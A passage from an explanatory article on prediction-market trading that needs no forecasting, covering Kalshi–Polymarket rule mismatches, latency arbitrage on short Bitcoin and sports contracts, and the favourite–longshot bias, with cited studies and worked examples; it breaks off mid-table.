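When both positions are on one exchange, the exchange can return the guaranteed part of the payout early. Kalshi's *Collateral return* gives the example of a trader betting on the number of passengers at US airport checkpoints, who buys YES on "above 1,000,000" for 80 cents and NO on "above 3,000,000" for 70 cents. At least one of these must pay $1, so Kalshi can return $1 of the $1.50 without taking any risk. The trader in the election example also has two positions that guarantee $1, but they are on different exchanges, so the trader must leave $988 in place for three months.

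That helps explain why the gaps persist. The return is often too small to be worth the wait, as it is with complete sets that traders must hold until settlement.

Legal limits also kept some traders off one exchange or the other. Kalshi mainly served US customers, while Polymarket had different restrictions. Polymarket has since opened a separate US exchange. In the month to December 4, 2026, Kalshi had 77% of prediction-market volume, Polymarket's US exchange had 11%, and its original exchange had 3%, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi vs. Polymarket*. More people can now trade on both brands, but it is unclear whether this has narrowed the price gaps.

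### When both contracts lose

The larger danger is that the two questions differ. In 2024, Polymarket's main presidential contract was to settle once the Associated Press, Fox News and NBC had all called the race, with the inauguration as a fallback. Kalshi waited for the inauguration. If all three had called the race for a candidate who never took office, that candidate's contract would have settled YES on Polymarket and NO on Kalshi.

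In that situation, a trader holding YES on Polymarket and NO on Kalshi collects $2, while a trader with the opposite pair collects nothing. So the difference in rules can help or hurt a trader, depending on which contract they bought on each exchange.

The pair that can lose tends to be cheaper, which draws traders to it. Monad's *Prediction market arbitrage* describes two questions about US government bitcoin holdings, with YES at 51% on Polymarket and 37% on Kalshi. Kalshi's rules also required confirmation by the New York Times or the White House. Buying YES on Kalshi for 37 cents and NO on Polymarket for 49 looked like a bargain at 86 cents in total. But if the government held bitcoin and the confirmation never came, both contracts would pay nothing.

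Suppose each price was right for its own rules, and anything that satisfied Kalshi's rules also satisfied Polymarket's. Then there was a 14% chance (51% minus 37%) that the outcome would satisfy only Polymarket's rules. The pair would pay $1 in the other 86% of cases, so its average payout was 86 cents, the same as its cost. The 14-cent discount was therefore a fair price for the risk created by the difference in wording.

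When the gap is only a few cents, even a small chance that both contracts lose can eliminate the expected profit. In the election example, the trader breaks even on average if that chance is 1.2% and there is no chance that both contracts win.

Kalshi and Polymarket took bets on nearly the same question about the Super Bowl in February 2026, and the answer was disputed. The question was who would perform in the halftime show, led by the singer Bad Bunny. The rapper Cardi B came on stage, danced and mouthed lyrics, but did not audibly sing or hold a microphone, according to *It's Not on the House*, by the law firm Steptoe. Traders had exchanged more than $47.3 million on Kalshi's question and over $10 million on Polymarket's.

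Under Kalshi's rules, singing and dancing counted as a performance, but only dancing in the background did not. It was unclear whether Cardi B had been singing. Kalshi used Rule 6.3(c) of its rulebook to settle at the last traded price, paying $0.26 for YES and $0.74 for NO. Polymarket paid $1 for YES. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* reports that one trader complained to the CFTC and asked for $3,700.

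A trader who had bought YES on Kalshi and NO on Polymarket for a total of $0.97 would have received $0.26 from Kalshi and nothing from Polymarket, losing $0.71 on a trade meant to earn $0.03. The opposite pair would have paid $1.74. Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) describes Kalshi's decision as essentially a refund, but the last traded price is not necessarily what a trader paid.

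Sometimes the two questions are visibly different. In May 2026, Kalshi asked whether the Senate would confirm Kevin Warsh as chair of the Federal Reserve by May 15, and Polymarket asked whether Jerome Powell would leave that post by May 16. On May 12, the two prices were less than 8 points apart. The Senate confirmed Warsh, so Kalshi settled as YES. But Powell stayed on briefly for the handover, and under Polymarket's rules temporary service did not count as leaving, so Polymarket settled as NO. Anyone who treated these as one question and bought YES on Polymarket and NO on Kalshi lost the entire stake.

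### Reading the rules

speculamarkets (2026), in *When confirmation isn't departure*, reports that Polymarket's price for Powell's departure fell from 89% to about 7% within four hours, although nothing about the handover itself had changed. Traders had apparently started reading the rules. Few of them can have made much from it at the higher price, since only $51 had changed hands in the previous 24 hours. Specula sells data on such differences, so it has an interest in the story, but the rule it quotes is explicit.

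For a trader who works between exchanges, reading the contract rules closely matters more than knowing about politics or central banking. The rules set the deadline, the source that decides the outcome, and what happens if the event is cancelled or only partly happens. Language models can read thousands of such rules, as they did for Gebele and Matthes.

A trader would still need to check the researchers' matches before betting on them. The instructions told the model to lean towards calling questions equivalent when details were missing, and to ignore contrived edge cases. That is sensible for studying prices, but a trader can lose money in those cases. When the researchers later compared rules and, where possible, outcomes, they found one pair labelled equivalent that clearly was not. Both exchanges had asked about New York City's highest temperature, but Kalshi used the weather station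 in Central Park and Polymarket used the one at LaGuardia Airport. Both the model and the human annotator had missed the difference.

None of this requires forecasting the event. The trader in the election example makes $11.87 whether they think the candidate has a 5% or 95% chance of winning. Recognising that two weather stations can record different temperatures also takes no skill at predicting the weather.

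The Cardi B question is a harder case. A trader could have understood both exchanges' rules perfectly and still not known how either would decide. Putting a probability on those decisions is a forecast, though of the exchanges' behavior rather than the halftime show. A cautious trader can avoid this kind of forecast by skipping any pair with unclear rules, but will probably miss some of the widest price gaps.

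## Speed: short Bitcoin contracts, live sport and breaking news

A price gap between Kalshi and Polymarket can last for months because closing it ties up money. Other gaps last less than a second, and the profit goes to whoever reaches the exchange first. The best-documented case is Polymarket's "up or down" contracts on Bitcoin, which settle every 5 or 15 minutes. Bitcoin's price is public, so it is possible to calculate how wrong a stale quote is.

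### What an up-or-down contract is worth

YES pays $1 if Bitcoin ends the period at or above its opening price. The official price comes from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Most Bitcoin trading happens outside Polymarket, above all on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that about 105,000 one-dollar contracts change hands on Polymarket in a median five-minute period, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. Bitcoin's price therefore usually moves on Binance first, and Polymarket's quotes follow.

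A simple formula shows how far they should move. Suppose Bitcoin is *d* dollars above its opening price with *t* minutes left, and σ is the standard deviation of its one-minute moves, a measure of their typical size. If the price is equally likely to go up or down from here, then

fair value of YES = Φ(*d* / (σ√*t*))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%. The formula uses a square root because ups and downs partly cancel, so the typical move over four minutes is only twice the typical move over one. *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?* (2026) values Bitcoin contracts similarly, but infers the volatility from the prices of Binance options.

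The same distance matters more as time runs out. If σ is $70, the formula gives these values when Bitcoin is $70 above its opening price:

| Time left | Fair value of YES |
|---|---|
| 9 minutes | $0.63 |
| 4 minutes | $0.69 |
| 1 minute | $0.84 |
| 15 seconds | $0.98 |

### One trade from signal to settlement

With four minutes left, Bitcoin is exactly at its opening price of $100,000. YES is worth 50 cents, and makers are bidding 49 cents and asking 51 cents. Then a large order on Binance raises Bitcoin's price by $70 in under a second. YES is now worth 69 cents, but the offer at 51 cents is still in the order book.

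A trader using a program that monitors Binance buys 100 YES contracts for $51, plus a fee of $1.75 at the 0.07 rate that Polymarket charged on crypto until November 20, 2026. Soon afterwards, makers move their quotes to $0.68 and $0.70. The trader can sell at once for $68, pay a second fee of $1.52 and keep $13.73, or wait four minutes and either make $47.25 or lose $52.75. Since YES wins 69% of the time, waiting earns $16.40 on average.

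The trader has to estimate σ, which is a kind of forecast, but a rough estimate is enough. If Bitcoin is twice as volatile as the trader thinks, YES is worth 60 cents, which is still more than the trader paid. The trade would stop making money on average only if volatility were about seven times the estimate.

Watching the wrong price is a more realistic danger. Dai and colleagues found that Binance's price usually differs from Chainlink's by about 0.025%, or $25 in this example. Binance's price finished on the same side of the opening price as the official result only about 85% of the time. Many of the disagreements presumably come from periods that end so close to the opening price that a $25 difference changes the winner.

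Since August 2026, Polymarket has also used an average price instead of a single reading, and the average now covers the final 60 seconds. An average varies less than a single price, but the formula still works before the final minute if the trader subtracts 40 seconds from the time left. In the example, this raises the fair value from 69 cents to 71, so averaging does not protect a stale offer four minutes from the close.

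### Growth and automation

Dai and colleagues date the first trades in 15-minute contracts to October 9, 2025, and the launch of five-minute contracts to February 12, 2026. *Faster, Shorter, More Automated* (Armani, 2026), an analysis of Dune's blockchain records, reports that the five-minute contracts overtook the 15-minute ones within two weeks. In the week of March 2, traders exchanged $385 million of five-minute contracts and $126 million of 15-minute ones, counted at face value. By the end of that month, up-or-down contracts of all lengths made up over 80% of Polymarket's crypto volume. Kalshi also offers 15-minute crypto contracts, and added gold and silver in August 2026.

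Armani classified the addresses that took offers by how often they traded, how many days they were active and how many different hours of the day they traded. Addresses that looked automated accounted for 55% of volume in five-minute contracts and 62% in 15-minute contracts, but only 31% in contracts lasting four hours or more. In a single month, 6,189 of these addresses made 56 million trades in five-minute contracts, while 43,898 casual addresses made 166,000. The automated addresses' trades averaged $6 or $7 on the two shortest contracts.

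These are shares of trading volume, and a bot can trade constantly without making money. They may also understate automated trading, because another 40% of five-minute volume came from addresses that traded often but fell below Armani's threshold for a bot.

### What fast traders have earned

The best-known success is the account 0x8dxd. Chepkova reported that it turned about $300 into more than $400,000 within a month by trading 15-minute contracts on Bitcoin and two other cryptocurrencies, buying when Polymarket's prices lagged behind those on Binance and Coinbase. *The Price Machine*, by thesynthesisai, reports that this happened between December 2025 and January 6, 2026, with a win rate of 98%.

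*The Price Machine* says the trades were in five-minute contracts, which were not yet trading at the time. The 98% win rate is also much higher than the 69% in the worked trade. The account could have bought in the last few seconds, when a small move nearly decides the result, or the count may include contracts sold early at a profit. People write about this account because it did so well, so its return is weak evidence of what a typical fast trader earns. The trades also took place before Polymarket charged takers any fee on these contracts.

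Young (2026) later set out to trade the 15-minute Bitcoin contracts using data from Binance, but failed and published the data in *OpenMarket* instead of a strategy. Between February and May 2026, Young recorded 15,148 occasions on which Bitcoin moved by at least 0.05% on Binance within a second. In 4,272 of them, the best bid on Polymarket for the "up" contract moved in the same direction within two seconds, with a median delay of 347 milliseconds. In many of the other cases, the outcome may have been so close to certain that the move didn't affect the contract's price, or makers may have already adjusted their quotes.

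Young then trained a statistical model on 43 measures of prices and orders, and simulated buying whenever the model estimated that a contract was underpriced. After a 1% fee and a 0.5% allowance for worse prices than expected, the simulated trades lost an average of 0.116 units each, where a losing trade cost one unit plus the fee. This is good evidence that watching Binance was not enough to make money by early 2026. It is weaker evidence about the fastest traders, because Young tested a general forecasting model, not a strategy of taking outdated offers in the third of a second after a price jump.

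Fast takers also don't seem to have left makers with an overall loss. In *Who Aggregates Information?*, Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026) examined about 24 hours of trading in five-minute Bitcoin contracts and found that makers finished $45,300 ahead and retail traders $66,700 behind. Some makers surely lost money on stale quotes, but makers as a group earned more than that from other traders.

### Fees, delays and a new settlement price

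Polymarket has changed the rules for these contracts repeatedly.

| Date in 2026 | Change for short crypto contracts |
|---|---|
| Early January | Taker fees begin on 15-minute contracts, peaking at 1.56% for prices of 50 cents |
| February 12 | Five-minute contracts launch with the same fees |
| March 30 | The peak fee rises to 1.80% |
| June 5 | Takers can no longer cancel an order during its 250-millisecond delay |
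| August 7 | Contracts begin settling on average prices |
| August 14 | The averaging window for five-minute contracts doubles to 60 seconds |
| August 17 | The delay falls from 250 to 50 milliseconds |
| September 4 | The delay rises to 150 milliseconds |
| November 20 | The 0.07 crypto fee rate ends, and no subject now has a rate above 0.05 |

*Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the January fee was meant to stop traders from profiting from slow quotes. All takers pay it, including slow ones, and it is highest at 50 cents, where a small move in Bitcoin changes the contract's value the most. In the worked trade, Bitcoin has to rise by about $3.50 to make the $0.51 offer worth taking if there is no fee, and by about $10 at the 0.07 rate. The fee therefore removes the profit from many small moves, but little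 of the profit from a $70 jump.

Polymarket briefly delays a taker's order before matching it, so a maker who notices the jump in time can cancel the stale offer. If a typical maker takes a third of a second to react, as in Young's data, a 150-millisecond delay will protect only the quicker makers. Polymarket once used a 500-millisecond delay, but traders noticed in early 2026 that it had disappeared without an announcement, according to an article carried by the crypto exchange MEXC.

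*Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026) reports that the June change made takers' orders irrevocable once the 250-millisecond delay began. Previously, a taker could have sent an order, watched Binance during the delay, and cancelled if Bitcoin fell back. The taker would have gained from this at the maker's expense.

Polymarket switched to average settlement prices after Dai and colleagues found signs that some traders were deliberately moving Bitcoin's price just before settlement. The change was aimed at that problem, not at stale quotes earlier in the period.

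Most of the evidence on how well the fees worked is about volume. In *Polymarket Fee Rollout*, pineanalytics found that daily crypto volume reached $100–120 million when Polymarket extended the fees to all crypto contracts in early March, then settled at $73–100 million, which is within the normal range of variation. Armani's figures on bots come from February and March, when the fees were already in force, so the fees did not drive automated traders away. They did take a share of the money, bringing in $17.8 million from short crypto contracts between January 7 and March 30. Polymarket passed roughly a fifth to a quarter of that on to makers.

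### Live sport

A basketball contract's fair value depends on the score, much as a Bitcoin contract's depends on Bitcoin's price. Teams that lead by six points with two minutes left win a fairly predictable share of games. When a player scores, the contract's fair value changes at once, but people watching a broadcast or stream see the basket seconds later.

Polymarket runs a free data feed that sends a message whenever a score changes, a period ends or a match finishes, and, in American football, whenever possession changes. Someone who connects a trading program to a feed like this can trade on a score change before a viewer whose stream is delayed, but not necessarily before a trader with a faster commercial feed or a seat in the arena.

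Exchanges delay orders in sports markets too. Polymarket holds takers' orders for one second. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025) reports that Crypto.com, another US exchange, delays its customers' sports orders by three seconds but exempts market makers. The exemption gives makers time to change their quotes before a customer's order reaches them, so a customer who reacts to a basket before the makers do may gain nothing.

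*When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (Angelini and De Angelis, 2026) compared Kalshi's prices for 1,438 NBA games with a model that estimated each team's chance of winning from the pre-game price and the state of play. When the model's estimate rose by 10 percentage points within a minute, Kalshi's price typically rose by only about 6.4 in that minute, then kept drifting towards the estimate for several more. After eye-catching plays, such as a three-point shot or a change of lead, the shortfall was much larger when few people were trading.

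Errors in the model could explain part of the shortfall, since any price looks slow to react when compared with a noisy benchmark. They would not easily explain the later drift in the price itself. Angelini and De Angelis found no simple way to profit from that drift after paying the spread. But they had only one observation per minute, so they could not see trades made in the first seconds after a basket, when a fast data feed is worth the most.

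They note that research on football mostly finds quicker adjustment. Croxson and Reade (2014) looked at goals scored just before half-time. Traders have no new play to react to during the break, so if prices had still been wrong when it began, they would have drifted during it. The study found that prices adjusted quickly and fully.

### Scheduled data and breaking news

Government statistics come out at an announced time. A contract on whether inflation exceeds 3% becomes nearly settled as soon as the figure appears, and a trader only has to compare that figure with the contract's threshold. But makers also know the schedule and can withdraw their offers a minute beforehand, so the fast trader depends on someone forgetting to do so.

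*Do Prediction Markets Forecast Cryptocurrency Volatility?* (2026) reports that trading volume in ten series of Kalshi contracts on economic data and policy was concentrated around scheduled announcements, such as Federal Reserve meetings, between January 2023 and March 2026. The prices and volumes are daily, which is too coarse to distinguish people who bet the evening before from programs that traded in the first second after an announcement.

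Unscheduled news is more dangerous for makers, because they do not know when to withdraw. It also leaves the fast trader with more to work out. If a minister is reported to have resigned, a contract on that resignation is easy to value, provided the report is true and meets the contract's rules. A contract on whether the government will fall by June is much harder. (A trader who acts before the news becomes public has inside information, which is a different advantage from speed.)

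### Speed that looks like accuracy

The Bitcoin trade passes the test for a non-forecasting strategy, because anyone who knew the formula could have calculated the trader's 69% from the public price. In live sport, the trader needs a model of how often leads hold up, but can build it once from old games and use it for every match. With the government that might fall by June, working out what the news implies is itself forecasting, so speed is only part of the advantage.

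Yet for the third of a second before the quotes move, the Bitcoin trader really does have a better probability than the market. Anyone who scores the trader against the posted price will see an advantage in accuracy as well as in money. With the posted midpoint at 50% and the true chance at 69%, the average Brier scores are:

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Posted price, before makers react | 0.250 |
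| Fast trader | 0.213 |
| Posted price, after makers react | 0.213 |

The fast trader's lead of 0.037 is gone a moment later, although the trader's forecast hasn't changed.

So replacing profit with a proper scoring rule does not by itself stop speed from counting as skill. The problem can also arise over much longer periods. Suppose a benchmark records the market price when it gives an AI agent a question about a football match, and the agent then searches the web for ten minutes. If a team scores during the search, the agent can beat the recorded price by reading the score.

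Part of the solution is to compare forecasts made with the same information. Young recorded Polymarket's price at the same moment as the model's other inputs, and the model had no advantage over the market. Its Brier score was 0.165, and the market's was 0.163.

Comparing a forecast with the market price at the same moment does not help if that price is stale. An evaluator could use the price from a few seconds or a minute later, but that price also reflects later news, which makes a good forecaster look worse. An extra minute of news hardly matters for an election contract with six months to run, but it matters a great deal for a five-minute Bitcoin contract. Such short contracts are probably a poor test of forecasting whichever benchmark price the evaluator chooses.

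### The case for fast traders

Fast traders arguably deserve their profits because they make prices informative. When they buy a stale offer at $0.51, the offer disappears and the displayed price moves closer to the contract's true value. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices cannot reflect all costly information, since nobody would then earn anything by gathering it. Data feeds and fast connections cost money, so if exchanges stopped traders from profiting from them, prices might stay wrong for longer.

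The Kalshi basketball data gives this argument some support. Prices took minutes to reflect public information and did worst where trading was thin. More fast traders in those games would probably have made the displayed probabilities more accurate for everyone who saw them. The same goes for an election contract just after a result comes in, when many people may be checking the price to find out what the result means.

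The argument is weaker for short Bitcoin contracts, because anyone who wants to know how Bitcoin's price has just moved can look at Binance. *The Price Machine* argues that when the most profitable participants are bots copying one price into another, prices converge faster but no longer gather people's beliefs about the future. This describes the five-minute contracts fairly well, but it goes too far as a description of prediction markets in general, since many of them have no outside price to copy.

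A fast trader's profit is a bad measure of how much the trader improved prices, even where faster prices are useful. Suppose two programs detect the $70 jump, and one reaches Polymarket a millisecond before the other. The first program gets the whole $16.40, but without it the price would have been wrong for only one more millisecond.

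## Nearly certain contracts and overpriced longshots

A trader without a fast connection can still follow a rule that uses only the price and the calendar. One such rule is to buy contracts at 95 to 99 cents when the outcome is nearly certain and hold them until they settle. Another is to sell contracts that cost a few cents. The positions are equivalent, since selling YES at 2 cents is the same as buying NO at 98 cents, but the reasons for expecting a profit differ. A buyer of near-certain contracts may be earning a payment for waiting, while a seller of longshots profits from people who overpay for them.

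### A dollar that arrives later

In 2025, Polymarket listed a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year, and for months NO traded at around 96 cents. That doesn't have to mean that anyone put the chance of a return at 4%. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, argue that a price is a probability multiplied by a discount for delay:

price = probability × *D*(*τ*)

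Here *τ* is the time until the contract pays out, and *D*(*τ*) is today's value of a dollar guaranteed on that date. If NO was practically certain, someone who bought it at 96 cents earned about 4.2% for leaving money on the exchange for most of a year.

Now take a 98-cent contract that settles in 30 days. The buyer gains 2 cents on 98, or 2.04%. Repeating the trade for a year and reinvesting the gains would earn

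(1 / 0.98)^(365/30) − 1 = 27.9%

The taker fee at Polymarket's 0.05 rate is about a tenth of a cent per contract, which lowers the annualized return to 26.3%. Before fees, the same 2-cent gain is an annualized return of 187% if the contract settles in a week and 2% if it settles in a year.

These rates assume that every contract pays out and that the trader immediately reinvests in a similar one. Few people would need a 28% annual return to wait a month, so a 98-cent price with 30 days left suggests that traders still have some doubt about the outcome.

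### How much traders charge for waiting

To separate the discount for waiting from the discount for doubt, Gebele and Matthes looked for Polymarket contracts whose outcomes were in as little doubt as possible. They kept markets that were open for at least two weeks and in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row. They dropped markets whose price later reversed sharply and events in which traders can convert their contracts early. Then, for each number of days to settlement, they looked at the highest prices. They reasoned that hardly anyone doubts these contracts, so the remaining discount mostly compensates traders for the delay and for the risk of leaving money on the platform. Any remaining doubt makes the estimate of that compensation too high.

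The estimated average required return depends on how close to the highest prices the cutoff is set. It was 3.06% a year based on the highest prices alone, 4.36% with a cutoff that ignored the most extreme 0.1% of observations, and 6.89% with one that ignored the most extreme 0.5%.

The required return was highest in the last few days before settlement. It fell steeply as the time to settlement lengthened, levelled off at about 20 days, and rose again to a peak at around 230 to 260 days. The smallest price step explains only part of the high rates near settlement. With a bid at 99.9 cents and an ask at $1, the midpoint is 99.95 cents, and gaining the last 0.05 cents in one day compounds to 20% a year, but the measured rates were higher than that.

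At 4.36% a year, a certain dollar due in 30 days is worth 99.65 cents today, so delay explains only about a third of a cent of the 2-cent discount on the 98-cent contract. If the price is accurate, the rest reflects a 1.7% chance that the contract pays nothing. The true chance may be lower, which would make the contract a bargain, but the buyer can't tell from the price alone.

Delay explains more when settlement is far away. Among contracts priced at 90 cents or more, the average gap between price and payout grew by about 1.7 cents for every extra 100 days until settlement. Dividing each price by the estimated discount removed 48–88% of that growth, and slightly more when the researchers estimated the discount from one set of events and applied it to another. Traders can't count on these gaps as profit, because they can't identify and exclude in advance the contracts whose prices will later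 reverse.

Traders are most clearly paid just for waiting when they buy a winning contract after everyone knows the result but before Polymarket has settled it. They don't need to forecast the event. Settlement takes two hours if nobody disputes the proposed outcome, and some holders sell at 99.9 cents rather than wait for the full dollar. The most successful buyer Gebele and Matthes identified made $23,616 from almost 35,000 such trades, typically earning 4 cents per trade after waiting about an hour. The top ten together made only about $104,000.

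### One loss cancels 52 gains

A trader who buys 100 contracts at 98 cents pays $98.10 including the fee, and makes $1.90 if the contracts win. Otherwise the trader loses the full $98.10, about as much as 52 winning trades earn. The trader needs to win 98.1% of these trades to break even.

Some losses come from the settlement process rather than the event. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous, 2026) examined 802,863 settled Polymarket markets. Where dispute records exist, traders formally challenged the outcome in 0.31% of markets, but those markets carried 5.8% of all trading volume. About 0.4% of markets ended in something other than a plain YES or NO, such as an even split of the dollar. If 0.4% of near-certain contracts paid 50 cents instead of $1, the average loss would be 0.2 cents per contract. That is a tenth of the gain on a contract bought at 98 cents and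 twice the gain on one bought at 99.9 cents.

A dispute can also turn a short wait into one of unknown length. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket contract on a peace deal with Iran was unresolved because traders disagreed about whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*).

A market can also settle against evidence that looked decisive. *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, by Cross, describes a $175.2 million market on MicroStrategy's bitcoin holdings. A regulatory filing confirmed that the company had sold 32 bitcoin before the deadline, but Polymarket then posted a clarification of the rules, and the market settled against the traders who had relied on the filing. One of them says he lost $500,000. Anyone who had bought at 98 cents after reading the filing would have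 thought they only had to wait to collect the remaining two cents.

Traders can avoid some of this risk without forecasting any event. Mahrous found that, after adjusting for other differences, the odds of a dispute were roughly five times as high for contracts with no identifiable source for the outcome as for contracts that settle from a mechanical data feed.

### Cheap contracts on Kalshi

The favourite–longshot bias is the tendency of low-priced contracts to win less often, and high-priced ones more often, than their prices imply. Researchers have long found it in horse racing. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, looked for it in 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. They recorded the last price before each market closed and, where possible, the price at 24-hour intervals over the previous ten days. Counting both the YES and NO sides, they had 313,972 prices.

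| Price paid | Number of prices | Average return after fees |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 cents | 106,209 | Loss of more than 60% |
| 11–50 cents | 50,201 | Losses that shrink as the price rises |
| 50–69 cents | 18,400 | Small gain |
| 70–99 cents | 139,162 | Small gain, statistically significant |

The losses look much larger than the gains because the stakes differ. Suppose a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time. Its buyer loses an average of 2 cents on a stake of 5, or 40%. Whoever takes the other side by buying NO at 95 cents gains the same 2 cents on average, which is only 2.1% of the stake. At Kalshi's 0.07 fee rate, a taker would keep about 1.7%.

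Bürgi and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the profits on YES contracts at each price. By that line, a 5-cent YES lost about 1.6 cents on average before fees, and a 95-cent YES gained about 1.5 cents.

A discount for delay is too small to explain this. At 7% a year, a ten-day wait lowers the value of a dollar by about 0.2 cents, and these prices are all from the last ten days before closing. Disagreement among traders was not enough by itself to match the pattern in returns, so Bürgi and colleagues needed a model in which traders also slightly overestimate small probabilities. In the version they present, traders on average give an event with a true chance of 15% about an 18% chance.

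The bias seems to have weakened in 2025, though the estimate for that year is imprecise and covers only four months. The line fitted to the 2025 data implies that a 95-cent YES contract gained only 0.1 cents before fees, down from 2.8 cents in 2024. A 5-cent YES still lost about 1.7 cents, so selling cheap YES contracts apparently remained profitable.

The surviving profits may be too small to attract professional traders. The median contract in the sample had only $8,982 staked on it in total. The best returns also went to makers, the traders who wait for a better price, because they are the usual sellers of longshots. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average while Kalshi charged them no fee.

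### Three averages on Polymarket

The evidence from Polymarket is less consistent. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analyzed 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. For every purchase in a settled market, they calculated what the buyer would have earned before fees by holding the contract until settlement, and averaged the results in three ways.

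| Method of averaging | Longshots (below 10 cents) | Favourites (90 cents or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.35% | +0.83% |
| Every contract counts equally | −6.30% | +0.28% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.09% | +0.39% |

The bias in longshots disappears when every event counts equally. The average per contract counts an event with forty contracts forty times, and longshots in events with many contracts tended to do worse. Longshots also did worse in the events that attracted the most money, which explains the large loss per dollar. That loss is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −47% to +8%.

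Even if buyers' 19% loss is real, sellers would earn only a small return. The average longshot cost 1.17 cents, so buyers lost about 0.23 cents per contract. A seller has to put up nearly 99 cents to earn that amount, a return of 0.23%. A taker's fee at the 0.05 rate would take a quarter of it.

The size of each sale can determine whether selling longshots is profitable. With every contract counted equally, longshots won slightly more often than their prices implied, by 0.24 percentage points, so a trader who sold one in each market would have lost about a quarter of a cent per sale. A trader who sold a dollar's worth in each market would have made money before fees. A dollar's worth is 100 contracts at 1 cent but only about 11 at 9 cents, so the same pricing error has a larger effect on profit at lower prices. This made the gains from overpriced longshots larger than the losses from underpriced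 ones.

The pattern also depends on the subject:

| Subject | Longshots, per contract | Longshots, per dollar | Favourites, per contract | Favourites, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% | +1.04% | +1.42% |
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% | +0.64% | +0.54% |
| Finance | −2.6% | −72.4% | +0.09% | +1.83% |
| Sports | +2.4% | +18.1% | −0.23% | +0.14% |
| Weather | −25.2% | +24.7% | +0.50% | +0.03% |

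The overpricing of longshots is clear in politics and crypto but absent in sports, where the gains on longshots are too uncertain to show the opposite bias. In weather, the direction of the bias depends on which average is used.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found similar differences across subjects in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, political contracts trading at 75 cents won about 89% of the time, while weather contracts at the same price won about 69% of the time. The political bias appeared at nearly every distance from settlement. Sports prices were nearly accurate in the last two days but too close to 50 cents more than a month ahead. Weather prices were too close to 50 cents when settlement was days or weeks away and too extreme in the final hours.

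Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, found the same reversal in contracts on the day's highest temperature in ten cities. Six hours before the hottest part of the day, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied, so a trader who bought them as nearly certain would have lost money.

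### Waiting or overpricing

If favourites are cheap mainly because they tie up money, the bias should be smaller in events where traders can convert positions early. The evidence conflicts. Gebele and Matthes found that the highest prices in such events were closer to $1, as their model predicts. But Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that favourites there earned an average of 1.29% per dollar, compared with 0.59% elsewhere, and that longshots lost more.

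Both findings can be true because one covers only nearly certain contracts, while the other covers all contracts priced above 90 cents. Convertible events also differ from other events in subject and number of outcomes. The two papers do not show how much of the profit comes from each cause, but the cost of waiting seems to explain the discount on nearly certain contracts that resolve far in the future better than it explains the losses on longshots.

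### Correcting a price without knowing the event

Someone who buys every suitable contract above 95 cents does not need to forecast anything, and the profit passes the test for a non-forecasting strategy to the extent that it is payment for waiting. Choosing well among these contracts does take forecasting, because most of the discount on a 98-cent contract with 30 days left reflects doubt about the outcome, and the trader has to judge which doubts are justified.

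Buying favourites out of habit does not seem to be enough to profit after fees. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe ranked accounts by how strongly they had favoured expensive contracts over the previous six months. In the following month, the top tenth earned 0.25% on those contracts before fees, while the other accounts earned 0.88%. At the 0.05 rate, the taker fee on a 95-cent contract is also 0.25% of the stake.

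Selling longshots is a harder case, because the seller has a better probability than the market. If 5-cent contracts win 3% of the time, a forecaster who replaces every 5% with 3% improves the average Brier score from 0.0295 to 0.0291. The improvement is tiny because the score squares the 2-point error, and most of the remaining score comes from uncertainty about which contracts will win.

Studies of actual prices mostly find small improvements too. When Gebele and Matthes corrected prices for delay, Brier scores improved by 0.16% to 0.80%. Qiu and Qiu fitted a more flexible correction to weather prices and found no significant improvement in later data. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of markets on whether people will achieve their own goals, reports that a correction fitted to older markets improved the Brier score by 2.5% for prices one day after a market opened, but that the gain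 for final prices was indistinguishable from zero.

Politics may be an exception. Le calculated how much of the Brier score on Kalshi comes from prices that are consistently too high or too low, which a fixed correction could remove. This part was 0.024 out of 0.119 in politics, but 0.001 or less in each of the other five subjects. Even the politics figure overstates the improvement a forecaster could expect, because it comes from the same data that the forecaster would use to fit the correction.

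This is better described as a non-forecasting strategy, because it relies on knowledge about the people who trade, which anyone can get from public records of past prices. The rule gives every 5-cent contract of the same kind the same 3% chance of winning, so it can't be used to tell which of them will win. There is a reasonable argument that this is still forecasting, since good forecasters start from how often similar events happen, and someone who knows that political favourites are underpriced knows something true. An evaluator who wants to measure knowledge of events can compare a forecaster with the corrected price instead of the raw one.

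### A 98% win rate that loses money

If prices are accurate, a trader who buys 98-cent contracts at random will win about 98% of the time and lose the fee on average. This trader has a 36% chance of winning 50 independent trades in a row. A high win rate is therefore weak evidence of skill unless the prices paid are also known.

Qiu and Qiu tested two trading rules on Polymarket's temperature contracts in July 2026, staking $10 on each trade. Both rules bought NO, one on longshots and the other on favourites.

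| Rule | Trades | Share won | Return after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
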